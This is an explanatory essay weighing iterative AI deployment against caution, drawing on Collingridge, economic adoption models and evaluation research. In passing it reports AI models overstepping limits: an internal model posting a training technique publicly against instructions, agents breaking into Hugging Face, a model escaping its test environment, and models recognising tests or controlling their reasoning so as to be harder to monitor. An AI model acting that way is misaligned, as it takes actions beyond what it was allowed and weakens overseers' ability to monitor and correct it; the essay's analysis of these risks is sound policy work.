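# Is AI being developed responsibly, or is society left to deal with the consequences later?

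## The two cases and what they disagree about

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as writing, coding, answering questions and, increasingly, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, puts weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more.

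Developers release AI systems before anyone fully understands how they behave, and they mostly admit this. Critics say this leaves everyone else to deal with the consequences. Defenders say that releasing systems in small, monitored steps, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, lets people find faults while they are still small. Much of the disagreement is about what a developer can still take back, which depends on how far a system has spread beyond the computers that trained it.

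### From training to open weights

The developer first trains the model. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and further training then shapes its behaviour. The developer alone controls this process and can retrain or delete the model. It would lose that control if someone stole the model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025. A test that reaches the internet can also end that control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own) attacked outside targets and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei (2026) calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

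Next the company uses the model itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. Deployment therefore covers any real use of a system, while release means deployment to people outside the company. The company decides on internal use with little outside scrutiny. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company using its best models to speed up its own research is also deciding what the public will get later and how soon. Laws in California and New York and a European Union code of practice require some reporting to regulators, but according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard procedure for it.

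A company can easily withdraw internal access to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. However, during an internal evaluation, the model had already posted a new training technique to a public code repository, against its instructions. Nothing bad came of it, but OpenAI could not withdraw the technique because other people were using it by the time the company closed the post.

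Staged access gives a few chosen outsiders the system before everyone else. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with selected businesses on a hosted service, where the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. The developer picks the group and decides when to widen it. Governments have begun to have a say, at least informally. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI altered its GPT-5.6 models during talks with the Trump administration before releasing them widely. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not say what the changes were.

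Anyone who signs up can use a public hosted service, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access, an arrangement that researchers call structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that these remain the developer's choices about its own product, and proposes that regulators take over part of the job. A fix reaches every user at once, though it can disrupt the work of other organisations that have built on the model. It also cannot recall what the model has already produced. Rivals can train their own models on those outputs, so some of the ability spreads even if the service closes.

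Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can roll back every copy or make users install a fix, and that safeguards are easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. Open weights also let poorer laboratories study models they could not afford to train, speakers of neglected languages adapt them, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Closed models give more control over risk, but they also concentrate power in the companies that hold them.

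### The case for caution

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers release systems whose behaviour and effects they cannot predict.
2. Corrections come after the harm.
3. Some harms are beyond repair, and there are more of them as systems grow stronger.
4. A slower course is available.

Developers therefore should not count on fixing problems later, and should deploy AI only as fast as they come to understand its risks. Stricter versions of the argument apply the same limit to building it.

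The usual evidence on prediction is that developers cannot guarantee how their models will behave. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and they cannot always foresee what behaviours training will produce. Mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability.

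There are two reasons to expect corrections to come late. Legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. The people harmed are also often not the developer's customers. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made this complaint about gradual release, warning that it may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

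The argument depends mostly on the premise about irreparable harm. If every harm could be fixed the way a patch fixes a wrong answer, late correction would be harmful and perhaps unjust, but societies accept that from many technologies. The worst case, human extinction, could not be corrected afterward. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would cause human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that.

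Because a slower course is available, the argument is a recommendation rather than just a complaint. Its supporters disagree a good deal about how much slower development should be. MIRI wants a halt with no set end date, while others want pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping development.

### The case for iterative deployment

This argument also has four premises:

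1. No test before release shows everything that happens in use.
2. Gradual release exposes faults while the stakes are low.
3. Developers and others can fix those faults before much stronger systems arrive.
4. Withholding systems has costs of its own: lost benefits, an unprepared public and an opening for less careful rivals.

The conclusion is that releasing successive systems in steps, and using each step to make the next one safer, is itself a safety method.

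OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is the fullest statement of the case that deploying AI helps make it safe. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, to arrive as a sudden jump. If it did, developers could learn little about it from today's systems, and it would make sense to treat those systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

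Both sides start from nearly the same premise, that before a system is used, developers do not know everything it will do. Advocates of caution take this as a reason to hold back, while their opponents take it as a reason to proceed gradually, since they believe more testing would never reveal everything. OpenAI drew the second lesson from its long-running model: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But that episode involved only internal use, so someone could accept everything OpenAI learned from it and still object to releasing the same model to the public.

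Withholding AI also has drawbacks. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, illustrates the loss of benefits with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the risk of an unprepared public. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that society needs time to contend with, understand and absorb each level of capability in turn. Amodei also argues that if careful developers abstain, authoritarian governments may end up with the technology. Holding back a model may not keep its abilities out of the world for long, since Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025.

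### Who holds what

Few of the people involved fully accept one case and reject the other. OpenAI is the main advocate of iterative deployment, which Altman calls "one of our best decisions ever" in OpenAI's *Ten years*. Yet Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. Anthropic builds and sells frontier models, but its chief executive argues for slowing the whole field. He does not argue for a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

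Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the international report, leans towards caution. The report recommends no policy, but in a statement printed in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* he called the gap between the pace of advance and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, is on the same side. Altman and Amodei both signed its one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

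Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, takes a position between the two camps. He defends gradual release, but told OpenAI that it was "a very dangerous mentality" to keep shipping unless critics could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He has since founded an institute to press for independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The audits Brundage (2026) proposes in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover internal use as well as public products. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a different middle position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change society over decades because institutions adopt it slowly, so building resilience will do more good than restricting who may have the models.

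### Where they part

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Nobody quoted here thinks that testing before release is complete. Most critics accept some release, and one complaint Nolan collected was that OpenAI's post left out staged deployment. OpenAI concedes that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release only what the model had made. Altman also expects periods when developers must work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

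The two sides disagree most deeply about whether harms can be corrected. Defenders of iterative deployment tend to have in mind a hosted service that the company can pause, patch and restore. Their critics are thinking of published weights, or of a system that has escaped human control. The two sides also mean different things by "correct", which can refer to stopping a harm, containing its spread, repairing the damage or preventing it from happening again. A patch can stop a fault and prevent its return without helping the person it has already hurt, so people can agree on all the facts of an incident and still dispute whether anyone corrected it.

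They also differ on whether progress is continuous. OpenAI compares the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because observers who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's releases would fit that description. Even small steps leave little time to fix problems if they come quickly enough, and Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors.

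People who share the same fears still disagree about whether slowing down is feasible. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but would achieve a lot now. Altman also supports pacing and accepts that it will have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, supports some preparation but considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and warns against deciding lightly to slow progress. If slowing is impossible, the first three premises of the case for caution could still be true, but its only remedy would be to make each release safer, which the defenders of iterative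 deployment say they are already doing.

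## Acting early with little knowledge or late with little control

The argument about late correction is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

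The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. People know little about a technology at first because many of its effects appear only once it is widely used. By then it is hard to control, because companies have invested in it, customers rely on it, and both resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. This gives the technology's supporters an early advantage in any political fight.

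The same article argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the bleakest reading of the dilemma. Rich countries did clean up their cars after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the machines were new. The article also credits nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed his dilemma at its worst, with a generally good record, and attributes this to layers of backup and to the small number of sites, run by competent organisations. The United States has had one large-scale failure at a commercial reactor, Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. Chernobyl caused roughly 35 early deaths, with about 4,000 more projected from cancer.

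These successes don't transfer easily to AI. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies still struggle with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. At least the last two apply to general-purpose AI, since much of its effect depends on what people do with it and its uses have no clear boundary. Acting late on pollution also worked only because nature could recover.

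### Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people will always make mistakes, and concluded that they should choose technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling describe his criteria for doing this. One is a decision's "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong. When that cost is unknown in advance, options with low fixed costs are safer because a mistake loses less money. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure.

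He wanted decisions to proceed in small steps, with the people affected taking part, and therefore concluded that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

His case studies included tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He found that long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending could lower the cost of a technology once it worked, but made mistakes very expensive. Competition made this worse because once rivals all race to improve the same design, nobody explores the alternatives, and experts whose careers depend on the design become poor critics of it.

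Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people real influence. They also see a tension between taking small steps and problems such as climate change that seem to need large, urgent ones.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put even more trust in trial and error. He distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing harm, from resilience, learning from harm and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

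His reason was that anticipation demands so much knowledge. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that people must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy would work without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight. It relies on resources that help against many kinds of trouble, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, and societies build these up by trying things. A rule that forbids every trial that might go wrong, which Wildavsky called "trial without error", therefore creates a danger of its own by holding back the growth of these resources.

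In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) reported that Wildavsky would choose anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If either is missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. Few of the risks people worry about from frontier AI meet both conditions.

But Wildavsky's argument also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. He held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Short pointed out that this requires the parts to fail independently of each other. Thousands of small firms trying different things meet that condition fairly well, but a fault in a single model with hundreds of millions of users reaches all of them at once. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society while paying little attention to who suffered from other people's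 errors, and that some damage may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Resilience depends on people surviving to recover, so it offers little guidance on a harm that might leave no survivors.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments now face a version of this problem called the "evidence dilemma". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) introduced the term to describe how policymakers must weigh imminent advances with little scientific evidence. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and mitigation may even be impossible if AI's abilities leap suddenly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to state policy.

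Collingridge worried that by the time people understood a technology, it would be too entrenched to change. The main concern in the AI reports' evidence dilemma is that capabilities will advance faster than the evidence. The reports also describe how regulation can become entrenched, so Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct applies to regulation as well as technology.

The 2025 report mentions two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. In the first, new evidence of a risk triggers specific protective measures. The second requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, its developer may release it under the first arrangement but not under the second.

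Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks altogether. They compare current calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language helped delay action and protect industry. They propose that the first rules should make it easier to identify and study risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. This seems a sensible way to act early, because a legislature can repeal a useless reporting duty with little harm done. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, similarly urge governments to keep as many options open as they can. Because AI can advance within months, the paper recommends building the capacity to govern it now, whether or not one is optimistic about the technology.

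### Two claims on Collingridge

Both sides of the AI dispute can use Collingridge's argument. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites him to support early regulation, because companies are putting AI into high-stakes sectors where problems may become embedded before anyone recognises them. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be difficult to reverse, but recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, still frames the question of when to act in Collingridge's terms.

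Iterative deployment resembles Collingridge's method of taking a step, looking for errors and correcting them before taking another. It departs from his method when the steps are large or hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Collingridge considered heavy capital spending on specialised infrastructure a warning sign. Data centres can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one, so this spending entrenches AI in general more than any particular system. The leading companies also compete along much the same technical route. Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power over such decisions, each with a veto, but in iterative deployment the developer mostly decides when to take the next step.

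The case for caution draws on David Collingridge's concern about entrenchment, and MIRI's argument against building superintelligence fits his advice to avoid projects that cannot be carried out in small steps. Supporters of caution depart from his view when they ask developers to prove a system safe before any use. He rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand, because he thought this standard encouraged experts to hide what they did not know.

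Collingridge's criteria are hard to apply mechanically to open weights. Open weights reduce dependence on a few large suppliers, which he would have liked, but the developer cannot recall them, so a mistake is almost impossible to correct.

### The value of waiting

Economists have tried to measure the value of keeping a decision open. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam next year, but if it builds the dam and then learns that the valley was precious, it can't restore the valley. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible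 commitment.

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, but not a dislike of risk. Even someone who cares only about average outcomes may do well to postpone a project that looks profitable on average, if waiting will reveal whether it would lose money.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. He calls this "independent learning". If people could find out about the consequences only by building, waiting a year would teach them nothing. The two main economic models of AI adoption differ on whether people can learn about the consequences without adopting the technology.

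### Two models of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They make four important assumptions:

- The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster.
- If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.
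- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.
- Society learns about the danger as time passes, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. When damages are large, a planner acting for society should adopt the new technology in a sector only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

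Here Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The damage from a disaster is δ times Q_N, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck. If η is zero, the right side is zero and the planner should switch as soon as the new technology is better, so in this model irreversibility is the only reason to delay.

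The best course is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent, the expected time until it arrives at 20 years, the damage at one to five times a sector's output, and the chance that adoption cannot be reversed at one half. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

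Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and makes a short delay matter less compared with the very large gains to come. The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers they assume. They discount the future at 4 percent, so a permanent loss counts for 500 times its first-year size if growth is 3.8 percent, but about 71 times if growth is 2.6 percent. In sectors where the damage would be small, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for faster adoption. The 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration of how the argument works rather than as a timetable.

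Their result about companies depends less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. The wrong sectors may even adopt it first, since AI disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this. If that is too difficult, a regulator can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

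Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, using AI brings a benefit, but AI may also be harmful, in which case the damage exceeds the benefit. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it is zero if no one has adopted it.

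Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage 40, and the probability of harm 0.3. Without any chance to learn, adoption loses 2 on average and the planner should refuse. But if the planner can reverse adoption, using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The planner then stops if it is and continues if it is not, which makes the second period worth 7 on average. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worth 5 over the two periods, so the planner should go ahead despite expecting a loss in the first.

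Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more careful, while a moderately pessimistic one may adopt a little in order to learn more. If everything is reversible, the best choice in his model is either full adoption or none. Releasing in small steps therefore makes sense only when some adoption cannot be undone, so it is odd to defend gradual release by saying that any problem can be patched.

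Gans says his model differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's in its assumption about learning. He calls their version "lab learning", because society can discover the harm without using the technology, and his own "learning by doing". Neither assumption fits every harm. Laboratories can study a drug before sale because it works in much the same way afterwards. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might teach society something, but note that it might also increase the risk.

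Discovering AI's harms through use probably takes less adoption than Gans assumes. In his model, a release to 1 percent of users has a 1 percent chance of revealing a harm. But 1 percent of 700 million weekly users is 7 million people, which is enough to expose many common faults. It may not be enough to reveal a gradual change in how a whole society learns or votes.

Education is a hard case. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as their example of irreversibility, since schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Gans uses harm to education as an example of a harm that laboratories may misjudge. If both are right, we would learn little by waiting, and a general rollout may be permanent, so limited trials in some schools are the best option.

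### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a system produces benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years, with no discounting, but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that causes 40 a year in harm. The defect would appear after one year of use, and the developer would then withdraw the system. The developer could instead spend the first year testing, which would catch half of such defects but leave only 19 years of use.

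If withdrawal ends the harm, releasing now gives a 0.9 chance of gaining 200 and a 0.1 chance of losing 30, which averages 177. Testing first gives a 0.9 chance of gaining 190, a 0.05 chance of losing 30, and a 0.05 chance that the tests catch the defect and nothing is gained or lost, which averages 169.5. The year of testing loses more than it saves, and would even if the tests were perfect.

Now suppose the harm continues until year 20 despite the withdrawal. A defective system released now earns 10 and costs 800, which reduces the value of immediate release to 101. If a defective system gets past the tests and causes harm for 19 years, it earns 10 and costs 760, but the chance of this is only 0.05, so testing first is worth 133.5.

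| | Release now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal ends the harm; tests catch half of defects | 177 | 169.5 |
| Harm continues to year 20; tests catch half of defects | 101 | 133.5 |
| Harm continues to year 20; tests catch nothing | 101 | 96 |

So the answer depends on whether people can reverse the harm and on what the tests can find. A delay alone is not a precaution, as the bottom row shows. If the tests catch nothing, the developer loses a year's benefit and releases the same system with the same risk. The quasi-option value of the year is 133.5 minus 96, or 37.5, and all of it comes from what the tests reveal.

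Most real harms would fall somewhere between ending at once and continuing in full. With these figures, testing first becomes the better choice once about a fifth of the annual harm persists after withdrawal. Even if withdrawal ends the harm completely, testing first is better when the defect goes unnoticed for more than six years, because the damage builds up in the meantime. Whether to test first therefore depends on how quickly a defect would be discovered and how much harm would persist, as well as on whether the developer can switch the system off.

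Collingridge would have disliked the probability of 0.1. Genus and Stirling describe him as hostile to methods that turn ignorance into a single figure, and nobody can measure the chance of a defect that nobody has yet imagined. But ranking the two options doesn't require a precise number. If withdrawal ends the harm, releasing now is better unless the probability exceeds 0.4. If the harm is permanent, testing first is better once the probability passes about 0.024. Between those two figures, the better choice depends on whether the harm is reversible.

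The developer may reach a different answer. Suppose it keeps the whole 10 a year but bears only a tenth of the harm, and a regulator forces it to withdraw a defective system. When the harm is permanent, releasing now is worth 173 to the developer and testing first is worth 167.7, although testing first would leave society as a whole 32.5 better off. This illustrates Acemoglu and Lensman's point about private firms. A developer can prefer to release early without being reckless, because other people bear most of the harm.

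In the permanent case, a year of testing is worth the delay if it catches more than about 7 percent of defects. That threshold is low, but it applies to the defects that matter, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

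## What developers know about a model when they release it

Delaying a release for tests is worthwhile only if the tests find something, so the premise that developers deploy models before understanding them depends on what tests can find. Understanding a model can mean knowing what it can do, how it tends to behave, why it behaves that way, or how it affects society. The developer of a chatbot that gives medical advice may know that it can pass a licensing exam. Other questions are how often it agrees with a patient who is wrong, and what in its weights and training makes it do so. Nobody can determine by examining the model whether people who use it stop going to the doctor.

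### One release in September 2026

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organisations. The tests cover seven areas: catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities.

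Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. One outside tester, METR (2026), a non-profit that studies what frontier models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. METR tried the model on a few tasks, but it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Its assessment was therefore closer to a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence than to an independent measurement of the model. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

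Anthropic reported several things that it could not settle:

- **Biology.** The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty".
- **Influence campaigns.** A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. The company called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people.
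- **Alignment.** Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.
- **Monitoring.** The model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic also accepted that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

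A developer that publishes all this has some knowledge of its models when it releases them, but it is still judging its own product. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What a model can do

Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also run trials in which people use the model for a realistic job. Success in any of these tests proves that the model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt or more time might have changed the result. This is a problem for safety testing, where the developer usually wants to show that a model can't do something.

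In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) was again uncertain about the abilities of the newer Mythos 5.2, though it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

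Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or risky it is in practice. Governments that disagree about regulation increasingly agree that this gap exists, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

Tests often make a model look better than it is. Its training data may have included the test questions, and most developers don't track or disclose this. Multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19 percent on complex tasks. Both studies are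 at least a year old, and models have become much better at programming since. Benchmarks can still mislead, though, because they leave out most of what makes a real job difficult.

Tests can also underestimate what a model will later be able to do. Many current models do better when they spend more computing time on each answer. Bengio and colleagues cite a model called s1, whose scores in mathematics and science rose substantially for this reason alone. Users can also connect a model to a web browser, a memory or other software that lets it carry out long tasks, and it can then do things it couldn't do in the developer's tests, even though its weights haven't changed. These later gains weaken rules that use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny.

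Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which may also distort the results. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of this awareness influencing a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour.

### Best performance and reliable performance

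Most benchmarks report how well a model does on one attempt, or on the best of several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how many easy questions models get right on every attempt. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The Google team put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time reduced these much less than it reduced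 errors with text.

If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Anyone who finds such a question can reproduce the fault, but a benchmark that leaves those questions out will not reveal it.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' score on a single attempt, and nobody asked the same person 16 times. But an office that hands a routine job to software expects it to work every time, and a developer that knows only the single-attempt score can't say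 whether it will.

### Whether a model's knowledge helps a novice

Models have outperformed experts on written biology tests, raising fears that they would help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles) made up the core of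 the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. More of its members also reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 cases that the team tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

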